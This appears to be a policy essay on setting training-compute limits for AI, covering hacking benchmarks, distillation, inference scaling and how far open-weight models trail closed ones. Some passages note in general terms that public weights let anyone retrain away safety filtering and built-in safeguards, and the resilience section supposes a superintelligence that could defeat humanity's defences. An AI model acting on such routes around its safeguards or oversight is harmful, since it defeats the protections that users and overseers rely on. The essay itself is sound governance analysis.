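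A saving of this kind is hard to repeat. Epoch cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1 per cent of pre-training compute, it catches up after eight months, and tripling it again then takes about as much compute as tripling the whole training run. Epoch therefore expected "GPT-6" to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not said whether GPT-6 Astra did.

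Post-training can still make a model much more capable. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, its earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model scores 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, compared with 66.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

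### Large runs with small returns

Grok 4 used more compute than any other model in the table and scored 147.4 on release. OpenAI's o3, then three months old, scored 147.3. A month after Grok 4's release, GPT-5 outscored both with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute on these estimates, though other estimates put it nearer a fifth.

Part of the reason is that capability rises slowly with compute. Among eleven models from 2023 in Epoch's data, each tenfold increase in training compute went with about 12 more ECI points. At that rate, doubling the compute adds only 3.5 points, and the uncertainty in one model's score is often larger (Epoch's interval for Grok 4 runs from 144 to 154). A company can spend hundreds of millions of dollars more on compute than a rival, and the rival could cancel out the advantage with a slightly better training recipe.

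xAI's recipe may also have been worse. Transformer reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked improvements that other companies had been working on. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University described xAI's approach as brute force: "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy." GPT-4.5 had disappointed too. You believes that OpenAI considered it worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model that Anthropic had released months before.

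Larger training runs may still improve models at the old rate, even though companies have put off the biggest ones. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and a 10^27 FLOP run would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for about three months. The company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Reasoning training gave similar gains with far less compute, so companies short of chips had reason to delay their biggest runs even if scaling still worked as well as before.

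The models trained with the most compute are not necessarily the most capable. A ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP would have stopped Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 but allowed GPT-5, which outscored all three.

### Distillation

A developer who distils a stronger model gets some of the benefit of a large training run without repeating it. Suppose a teacher took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 1 trillion parameters for each token. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so writing 10 billion tokens of worked solutions costs:

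2 × 10^12 × 10^10 = 2 × 10^22 FLOP

If the student's own training takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP, generating those solutions adds 0.4 per cent. The European Commission's rules count the compute used to generate the solutions but not the compute used to train the teacher, so the official total is about 5.02 × 10^24 FLOP. Including the teacher's training would raise the total to 5.05 × 10^26 FLOP, about 100 times as much.

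Epoch asks whether the larger figure, which includes the teacher's compute, is the right one. That depends on the purpose. The smaller figure measures the obstacle for someone who already has access to a teacher, but it is a bad guide to what a developer could do without a stronger model to learn from. Always adding the teacher's compute would count the same training run a hundred times if one teacher had a hundred students.

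If a ban stopped everyone from training new models above the limit, student models would eventually have no better teacher models to learn from. But the draft treaty would let people keep using the teacher models that already exist.

How much the leading open-weight models owe to distillation is only partly documented. DeepSeek published versions of Alibaba's Qwen 14B and Meta's Llama 70B that it had trained on R1's outputs, and it used R1 to improve V3. The March 2025 version of V3 scores 137.2 on the ECI, against 137.7 for GPT-4.5, and was trained with less than a hundredth of the compute. Distillation from R1 can't account for such a large difference in compute, because R1 was also trained with far less compute than GPT-4.5. DeepSeek would also have needed an efficient design, good data, or outputs from someone else's larger model.

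Moonshot may have improved Kimi K3 by using a rival's model without permission, but this is disputed. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, as Forkast, a news site, reported when Moonshot released K3's parameters in the summer of 2026. Anthropic had earlier made its own accusations, involving about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Even if the allegations are true, they don't show how much of K3's ability came from Fable. K3 is also much larger than its predecessor, K2, with 104.2 billion active parameters compared with 32 billion, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* puts its training at about 2.5 times as efficient.

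In a joint British and American test, K3 did far worse than the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. A distilled model learns mostly from the answers its teacher gives. If Fable refuses requests for attacks, someone copying its answers will collect plenty of good programming and very few working exploits. Distillation would then improve general ability faster than some dangerous abilities, at least where the teacher's refusals are effective.

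### The choice of training data

K3's weakness in hacking lasted about three months. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 had solved 33.3 per cent of tasks. Moonshot then trained two versions of K3.1 Pro, one with material about cyberattacks and one without, and released the second. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

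| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Leaving out the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The two versions share the same pre-training, and removing a narrow slice of later data would hardly change the total compute. A dangerous ability can therefore change noticeably with almost no change in the training compute that a limit would restrict.

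However, the cuts were much less effective than the headline suggests. The released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as K3. Moonshot started from K3, so it could remove material only from the later training, and the new model kept whatever K3 had learned about attacks during pre-training. K3.1 Pro was also a far better programmer than K3, and AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly comes from being good at programming and working independently. Filtering the pre-training data as well might have achieved more, but Moonshot would have had to retrain the model from scratch.

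The filter is also easy to undo. The parameters are public, so anyone with suitable data and a modest amount of compute can train the model further on cyberattacks. That would take far less compute than the original training and would fall below a threshold set for frontier pre-training.

Training data can matter more when an ability depends on specialised knowledge that general skill doesn't supply. Much of programming is useful for attacking software, but very little ordinary web text is about growing viruses. Removing the relevant virology papers from the training data might therefore reduce a model's help with biological weapons by more than Moonshot reduced its own model's help with hacking, though Moonshot's experiment doesn't test this.

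### Inference compute

Developers and users can also use compute after training ends. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. In sequential scaling, the model writes a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. In parallel scaling, it makes many separate attempts, and a program or a vote picks the best.

Game-playing computers showed the same trade-off between training and search earlier. IBM's Deep Blue played chess by examining more than 100 million positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaGo examined far fewer positions in Go, a harder game, because it had been trained to pick out the moves worth considering.

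For language models, accuracy tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of inference compute. If it also does so with training compute, over a limited range, then:

accuracy = a × log C + b × log I + constant

If each tenfold increase in training compute adds a points of accuracy and each tenfold increase in inference compute adds b points, a developer using 1/r as much training compute needs r^(a/b) times as much inference compute to reach the same accuracy. In an invented example where a is 10 and b is 5, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 100 times as much inference compute.

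The hacking tests of 2026 give a rough exchange rate for a real task. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts and the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview in 6. If attempts are independent, K3 needs about nine of them to have the same chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.9^9 ≈ 0.61

Nine times as many attempts therefore made up for the difference between an open-weight model and one of the best closed models of the spring. But the models had only ten attempts each, so K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, which makes the factor of nine very uncertain. Calculating how much training compute the extra attempts replaced would require the training compute of both models, and Anthropic has not published its figure. Epoch's tenfold saving from reasoning training is the closest comparable figure in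 FLOP, but it combines the effect of the training with the effect of the longer answers.

Repeated attempts help little when a model has almost no chance of success on each one. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. More attempts would not help if its true chance was zero, and even at 1 in 1,000 it would need about 690 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. Those attempts would cost about $116,000 at $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run.

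Repeated attempts also help only if someone can recognise which one succeeded, which is much easier in hacking than in laboratory work. Choosing the most common answer does not solve this if the model usually makes the same mistake. Real attackers may also get fewer than nine attempts, since each failure can alert the defenders.

Longer reasoning also has limits. Models become less reliable over very long texts, and equal gains in score require exponentially more compute. If each tenfold increase in inference compute adds 10 points, going from 60 to 90 per cent takes a thousand times as much. Still, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point to tasks on which performance had stopped improving with model size until models began to reason step by step, so inference can sometimes bring out an ability that more training had not.

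Supporters of compute limits reply that heavy inference also needs large clusters, which inspectors can find. Whether a dangerous use would need a large cluster depends on the danger. AISI capped each attempt at The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. For a model of K3's size, that is about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a millionth of what training such a model probably takes. The main difficulty would be memory, because K3's parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, slightly more than the combined memory of the 16 H100s that the draft treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored. Compressing the model could get around that.

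The reply is much stronger for AI research, because an automated research workforce would need enough chips to be visible, whereas a single attack would not. Suppose a developer wants to run 10,000 copies of a model with 1 trillion active parameters, each writing 50 tokens a second. That takes 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 5,000 H100s running at a tenth of their 8-bit peak, which is typical when chips generate text one token at a time.

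Even so, inference is easier to spread out than training. The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so developers prefer to keep them in one place, whereas separate attempts at a task can run in different countries. Plenty of capacity is also available to rent. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the five leading American developers together were probably using less than half of the world's AI compute.

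### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Better post-training, distillation and efficient designs have kept open-weight models close to the frontier with much less compute. Raschka (2026) gives the most recent estimate of the gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, based on when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

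A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's parameters on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. An average over time is steadier, and other researchers have produced several:

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | ECI, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
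| Mozilla | METR's task lengths, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, up to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, Epoch's separate index | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's four-month estimate is generous to open models because it counts one as having caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that with a lag of 4.4 months, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can.

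The bigger problem is that developers can train for public tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were roughly twice as far behind on benchmarks with secret questions as on those with public ones. AISI judged that GLM-5.2, the best open model of June 2026, was 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places its successor, GLM-5.3, at the upper end of the 4-to-7-month range.

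A reasonable overall estimate of the gap in late 2026 is three to six months in general ability on public tests, and around six months in hacking. The true gap may be wider, because closed developers keep some of their best models private for a time.

The compute behind the open models is easier to estimate, since their makers publish more. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, which makes about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, Epoch estimates 9.7 × 10^24. The model has 49 billion active parameters, so that figure implies about 33 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used as many tokens for K3:

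6 × (104.2 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

K3.1 Pro's extra post-training adds to this compute, so the open frontier of late 2026 probably lies between 10^25 and a few times 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 are an example of the gap in compute where figures exist for both models. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5, used about an eleventh of the compute, and scores 1.8 points lower.

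Moonshot caught up partly by using more training compute, as frontier developers had done. On these figures, it increased its training compute about sevenfold between K2 and K3, in roughly a year.

### How well compute still predicts capability

When a developer changes only the amount of compute, the old relationship between compute and capability holds up well. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with about 30 times the compute of the 8-billion version, and it scores 13.5 points higher on the ECI, or 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The 13- and 70-billion versions of Llama 2 differ by 11 points per tenfold increase. Both rates are close to the 12 points per tenfold increase among the eleven models of 2023, which came from several companies.

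Those eleven models range from 5 × 10^22 to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the correlation between their ECI scores and the logarithm of their compute is 0.89. For eleven models released between July 2025 and January 2026, which range from 3 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the correlation is only 0.55, and each tenfold increase in compute is associated with an ECI score about 2.5 points higher. The table gives the chance, under each trend, that a model with more compute scores higher than another from the same period, assuming that scores are normally distributed around the trend.

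| Difference in compute | 2023 models | 2025–26 models |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 70% | 58% |
| 10× | 96% | 74% |
| 100× | over 99% | 90% |

In 2023, a model trained with ten times the compute of another was almost certainly the better one. By 2025, the same certainty required more than a hundredfold difference. With only a twofold difference in 2025, picking the model with more compute was not much more reliable than tossing a coin.

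The evidence for the later trend is weak. Only three of its eleven models used more than 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch's compute estimates for all three are speculative. The 95 per cent interval for the gain from each tenfold increase in compute runs from about zero to five points. Epoch also scores only models that have enough benchmark results, so a model trained with little compute usually appears in the data because it did unusually well. Adding dozens of mediocre low-compute models that nobody tested would make compute look more important.

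Developers of the cheap models of 2025 could learn from the outputs and published methods of companies that had spent far more. So the weak correlation between training compute and capability doesn't mean that the same abilities would have appeared as early if nobody had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

Compute also remains important to progress at the frontier. If training compute grows fivefold a year and a tenfold increase still adds 12 points when the method stays the same, larger runs supply about 8 of the 14 points that the frontier gains each year. Stopping that growth would probably slow general progress a good deal. But a model's training compute, known to within a factor of ten, is now a poor guide to how it ranks against its contemporaries, and a worse guide to whether it can hack.

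## Where a compute limit could sit, given this evidence

The earlier formula for a lasting limit, L = C / g^t, left out the chance that the starting figure is wrong. Let D be the training compute at which a particular danger first appears, and u the factor by which the estimate of D may be too high. With g and t as before, the highest limit that should keep new models short of the danger is:

T = D / (g^t × u)

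Suppose that D is 10^26 FLOP, that the limit must last two years, and that D may be three times too high. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, as the draft treaty assumes, then:

T = 10^26 / (3^2 × 3) ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

If it falls tenfold a year, which was Ho's best guess, T is 3.3 × 10^23. Here is the limit in FLOP for other rates and periods, with D and u unchanged:

| Limit must last | 2× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year | 50× a year |
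|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 years | 8.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| 5 years | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^17 |

One H100 at full speed performs 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP in less than two minutes, so nobody could enforce the lowest of these limits.

For a limit that lasts two years or more, uncertainty about g matters most. Ho's 80 per cent interval for g runs from 2× to 50× a year, a range that changes a two-year limit by a factor of 625. The estimate of D would have to be uncertain by almost three orders of magnitude to matter as much. Over five years, the same range changes the limit by a factor of almost ten million.

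A threefold safety margin is also far too small to cover a mistake about g. If regulators plan for a tenfold yearly fall and the true fall is fiftyfold, a limit set for two years will be 25 times too high by the end of that period.

Governments can choose t but not g or D. With D and u as before and a tenfold yearly fall, a regulator that revised the limit every six months could start at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.3 × 10^23. It would then have to cut the limit by a factor of about three at each review, reaching the same 3.3 × 10^23 in the last half-year. Frequent revision therefore allows larger training runs only until then.

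The legal tools for quick revision exist. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission change its threshold without the full approval of Parliament. In the United States, Congress can let an agency put a rule into force before taking public comments, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Lowering the limit may be harder politically than procedurally, because each cut would outlaw training runs that companies had already bought chips for.

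### The dangerous level is an assumption

The 10^26 in this example is only illustrative, and the right value depends on the danger. For hacking at OpenAI's Critical level, D is at most the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra, a figure OpenAI has not published. D could be much lower, because OpenAI had no reason to look for the least compute that would reach that level. For superintelligence, nobody knows D to within several orders of magnitude.

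The value of u depends on how testers determined D. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that improvements made after training can be worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute, and suggests a safety buffer to allow for them. If u is 30, the two-year limit falls to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP at a threefold yearly rate and 3.3 × 10^22 at a tenfold rate. But if D comes from a model that testers had already given good tools and plenty of inference compute, most of that buffer is for improvements already included in D.

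The formula also works backwards, to show what someone has to believe in order to defend a given limit. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the levels at which four proposals would ban training. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP. The table gives 10^25 for Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 for plans by Miotti and by Aguirre. For each to last two years with a margin of three, danger would have to begin at these levels:

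| Ban begins at (FLOP) | D if compute falls 3× a year | D if it falls 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^27 |
| 10^27 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^29 |

The largest training run with a public estimate, Grok 4's, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Someone who wants a ban at 10^27 FLOP to last two years must therefore think that danger begins at more than 50 times that level, or expect something else to hold progress back. Miotti's plan also caps the speed of a computing cluster at 10^19 FLOP/s. At that speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years. Aguirre's cap is ten times higher, which allows the same run in 116 days.

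The same advocate can propose very different limits. In 2023, Miotti and Wasil suggested 10^24 FLOP as the starting point for a moratorium, a thousandth of the 10^27 FLOP threshold for the ban in Miotti's other plan.

### Why some thresholds have to rise

A rule meant only for frontier models has the opposite problem, because more models exceed any fixed compute threshold every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how many released models would exceed the European and American thresholds. The figures are medians, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

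| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

They assumed that the compute available for AI grows about fourfold a year and that developers spend 30 to 40 per cent of it on training models for release. They then divided the training compute between large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The method reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023 reasonably well, with every actual count inside the 90 per cent range.

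Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027, started from the largest training run instead. Its scenarios for 2030 range from 61 such models if investment stalls to 528 if investors expect AI to automate much of the economy. The two projections agree fairly well for 2026, but both rely on Epoch's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. Outsiders also can't check the true count, because the leading companies no longer publish their training compute.

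Lower thresholds cover far more models. Only two models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and by May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324. Epoch counts a base model and its post-trained versions, such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1, as one model, so a law that treats each version separately would cover even more.

A threshold that tracks the frontier has to rise about 4.6-fold a year, Epoch's figure for the growth of the largest training run. A threshold that tracks a fixed level of capability has to fall by a factor of three or ten each year. If both start at 10^26 FLOP, after two years the first is 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP and the second is 1.1 × 10^25 or 10^24 FLOP, so they differ by a factor of 190 or 2,100.

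Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, deliberately leaves open whether thresholds should rise or fall. It focuses on catching new dangers when they first appear, and a rising threshold makes sense for that purpose. But models have since developed some of the dangerous capabilities that were then hypothetical. A regulator now has reason to use two thresholds, a rising one for models that might have new capabilities and a falling one for models that might repeat capabilities already known to be dangerous. The falling threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, so the tests it requires would have to be cheap. Cheap tests seem feasible for hacking and much harder to develop for biology.

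### Limits relative to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also examine thresholds that move automatically. Every three months, for example, a regulator could look up the largest training run so far and cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. They expect such a rule to cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90 per cent range of about 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around those numbers, which it could not do with a fixed threshold.

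A relative threshold is flawed because a model's danger doesn't depend on how large other models are. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the cut-off would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which just covers a model of GPT-5's size on Epoch's estimate. Once somebody completes a run of 10^27 FLOP, the cut-off would rise to 10^26 and a new model just like GPT-5 would be exempt, although GPT-5 outscored Grok 4. One company's wasteful run could therefore exempt its rivals' models from testing. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, so developers would at least have to report it confidentially.

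A ban based on a relative threshold would limit how fast the largest training run can grow. If the law let that run at most double each year, a tenfold increase would take at least 3.3 years, instead of 1.5 at the recent rate. Testers would have longer to examine each generation, and nobody would need to know D. But better methods would still get more capability from the same compute, and the largest run could keep growing, so this limit would not satisfy someone who thinks the next generation could be fatal.

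### What experts thought of compute thresholds

Experts were already divided over compute thresholds before the models of 2026 appeared. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 people from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). The statement that some thresholds should use training compute scored 0.28 on average, and its ratings varied more than those of any other statement.

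Respondents agreed much more (1.20) that compute alone should not be used to decide whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. A ban based only on compute would use it in roughly that way. Respondents also favoured using compute to pick out systems for closer scrutiny (0.68), though those from the private sector leaned slightly against even this (−0.17), while everyone else favoured it (0.79). Companies would bear the cost of the scrutiny, which may explain part of the difference, but their staff may also know more about how weakly compute predicts ability.

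The survey also asked about nine ways to justify a threshold. The approach considered here, basing compute thresholds on the compute used to train existing models, ranked near the bottom. Threat models, which are accounts of how an ability would lead to harm, ranked first as a basis for capability thresholds. The survey took place before any model could break into a hardened network, so opinions may have changed since.

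### A low limit with a ban on research

Barnett, Scher and colleagues would set a low limit early and restrict any research that weakens it. The formula shows why they want both. If a research ban cut the yearly fall in the compute needed from tenfold to 1.5-fold, the two-year limit in the example would rise from 3.3 × 10^23 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. People who think a limit of 10^24 FLOP is far too strict therefore have some reason to want restrictions on research. Without those restrictions, the limit would have to be much lower or expire much sooner.

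According to Barnett, a training limit works only if dangerous models need clusters large enough to monitor and models below the limit stay harmless. Better methods undermine both conditions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, about 1,000 would be enough two years later. If that continued, the 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could train the model just as quickly after 5.9 years, or after 2.8 years at a tenfold yearly rate.

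Developers might also spread one large training run over many small clusters. Barnett suggests several responses, including capping the memory of unmonitored clusters and having internet providers look for the traffic that such a run would produce. A competent developer might be able to disguise this traffic.

Enforcing a research ban would be harder than enforcing a limit on chips. Barnett suggests tracking AI researchers and interviewing them regularly, which might work because relatively few people can advance the frontier. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and no state could easily prove that it had no secret programme. Restrictions on people would also achieve much less once AI systems can do the research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this problem may already have begun.

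Critics can fairly object that such a plan would give up enormous benefits to avoid a danger whose level nobody knows. Barnett replies that many of the relevant changes are irreversible and that nobody has a reliable sign of when it will be too late. This is a good reason to act early, but like the comparison with driving through fog, it doesn't establish a specific compute limit, and Barnett doesn't name one.

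Barnett doesn't call for an immediate halt either, but recommends groundwork that would make one possible later, such as locating existing AI chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, developing ways to check what chips are doing, and holding talks between the United States and China. This groundwork is much easier to defend than any particular limit because it doesn't require an estimate of D. It would still have drawbacks, since Barnett also wants chips that work only while they report their location, and fewer direct sales to small buyers.

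### Compute as a filter

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, which Heim co-wrote with researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, argues, as Heim and Koessler do, that compute should be only a first filter and that regulators should keep updating the threshold.

The article also considers using several thresholds, with heavier duties at higher levels and a lower threshold for open-weight models. It discusses a proposal to define the threshold in effective compute, so that it would adjust for better methods much as a pension adjusts for inflation. But no agreed index exists. Estimates of the yearly gain from better methods range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold, so regulators and companies would argue over the index instead of the threshold.

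The main problem with the compute filter in late 2026 is that it can miss capable models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, is good at exploiting real software flaws, but its training compute is probably above the European threshold and below the one in the American state laws.

Regulators could lower the threshold, or they could add a way to cover smaller models with similar abilities, as the European Commission can and as versions of the vetoed California bill would have done. Transformer calls such a clause "a bit of a fudge", and it brings back the problem that compute was supposed to solve, since somebody has to notice the model first. That is easy for well-known open-weight models but much harder for a model that a company uses only internally.

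### The case against relying on compute

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the AI developer Cohere, summarises Sara Hooker's objections to compute thresholds. Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab at the time, argues that compute is a poor guide to a model's ability, which is itself a poor guide to risk. A threshold may also encourage developers to stay just below it instead of making their models safer.

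Many of the paper's examples compare small models with large ones. For instance, Llama 3 8B beats Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. But training compute depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters, so a gap in size overstates the gap in compute. The small models are also mostly newer. These examples are therefore good evidence against a threshold that stays fixed for years, but weaker evidence against one that regulators revise. Cohere itself recommends thresholds that change over time, alongside other measures.

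If regulators stopped using compute altogether, they would still have to decide which models to test. Transformer argues that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would ruin start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on obviously harmless models. That argument was more convincing in 2024, when small models could do little harm. As known dangerous capabilities come to require less compute, fewer models are obviously harmless.

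Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, take a position between Hooker's and that of the filter's supporters. They advise against using training compute alone and would use it, if at all, as an easy first screen. They compare thresholds based on the developer's size, the cost of training (including compute), the model's abilities or risks, and its effect on the world. A threshold should match the rule's purpose, but it must also be practical. For example, a developer learns about a model's effects only after release, so duties that apply during training can't depend on them.

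They also want regulators to be able to replace the measure, not only the threshold. This is sensible, given how quickly reasoning training weakened the link between pre-training compute and ability. They caution against ordinary measures of company size, because a small company like DeepSeek can build an influential model. California's SB 53 nevertheless uses both training compute and revenue.

### Rules for inference

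*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that heavier use of inference compute could make regulating by training compute unworkable. It says this hasn't happened yet mainly because many methods of using inference compute stop helping after a certain point. For example, someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it. One possible fix is to add a second, lower threshold alongside the one at 10^26 FLOP.

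*Beyond Training* suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured. If inference could replace 99 per cent of the training compute, u would have to be at least 100, and the two-year limit would fall to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP even at a threefold yearly rate.

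The paper instead proposes keeping training thresholds as a first screen and adding controls on how people run models. It assesses twenty such controls and finds that major companies already use the basic technology for fifteen of them. The same cloud companies rent out chips for training and for running models, so they could check customers' identities and keep records in both cases. But they would have to handle huge numbers of small requests, and monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does.

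None of the twenty controls is adequate against a well-resourced state that runs a model itself, and anyone who can retrain a model can remove its built-in safeguards. The controls mostly don't reach open-weight models on private computers. Controls on inference are therefore useful against ordinary criminals who use commercial services, but least useful in the cases that worry supporters of a training ban.

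### Tests and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put less weight on controlling capabilities. They expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence. On this view, governments should test models, fix vulnerable systems and prepare for failures, because dangerous abilities will eventually spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly argues that work on AI risk has concentrated on which capabilities developers build and release, and that society must also get better at adapting.

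The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* supports the claim about slow change with examples from fields where errors can do serious harm. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, so they adopt new methods decades late.

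Slow adoption is less reassuring when it comes to attackers, because criminals don't need to validate a tool before using it. The hospitals and power companies that have to defend themselves tend to change slowly. In November, Britain's NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, which fits this worry.

The great advantage of resilience over a compute limit is that it works whatever the values of D and g. Patching software protects against an attack whether the attacker's model took 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP to train. But resilience can't be enough for someone who fears superintelligence, because a system able to defeat humanity could presumably defeat those defences too. Whether resilience can replace a limit therefore depends mostly on the danger being considered.

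### If dangerous models already exist

A limit on new training is less useful once someone has trained a dangerous model, and how much less depends on who has the model's parameters.

| Who has the dangerous model | What a limit on new training can still do |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Prevent it, if the limit is low enough |
| One company, which keeps it secure | Delay everyone else |
| A company and a thief | Delay everyone who can't get a copy |
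| Anyone, because the parameters are public | Nothing about this danger, though it may delay worse ones |

For hacking, December 2026 probably falls in the second row. OpenAI has not released Astra's weights, and open-weight models are around six months behind in hacking. Suppose that Astra's abilities require 10^26 FLOP and that training compute is limited worldwide to 10^24 FLOP. The compute needed would fall to the limit in 4.2 years if it fell threefold a year, or in two years if it fell tenfold a year. The limit would therefore add between 1.5 and about 3.7 years to the six-month lag of open-weight models.

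That estimate is probably too generous. Developers could start from K3.1 Pro, whose parameters are already public, and improve it with post-training. The draft treaty limits post-training too, but Moonshot's experience suggests that a good deal of hacking ability can come from this stage. Developers could also train the model on the answers of stronger models, if companies kept selling access to them.

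A compute limit and work on resilience complement each other, because the delay a limit creates only postpones the harm if nobody uses it to prepare. Two extra years would let software companies use models like Astra to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. In biology, two years might be enough to extend the screening of DNA orders, though perhaps not to develop new vaccines.

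Once the parameters are public, governments would also have to control the running of models, which Barnett considers prohibitively difficult. A training limit could still slow the development of more dangerous models, but less reliably than before, especially if the public model could do AI research.

For superintelligence, the first row still applies, so a training limit could in principle prevent it, but nobody has a usable estimate of D for it. Testers know much more about where hacking becomes dangerous, but only because models have already reached that point.
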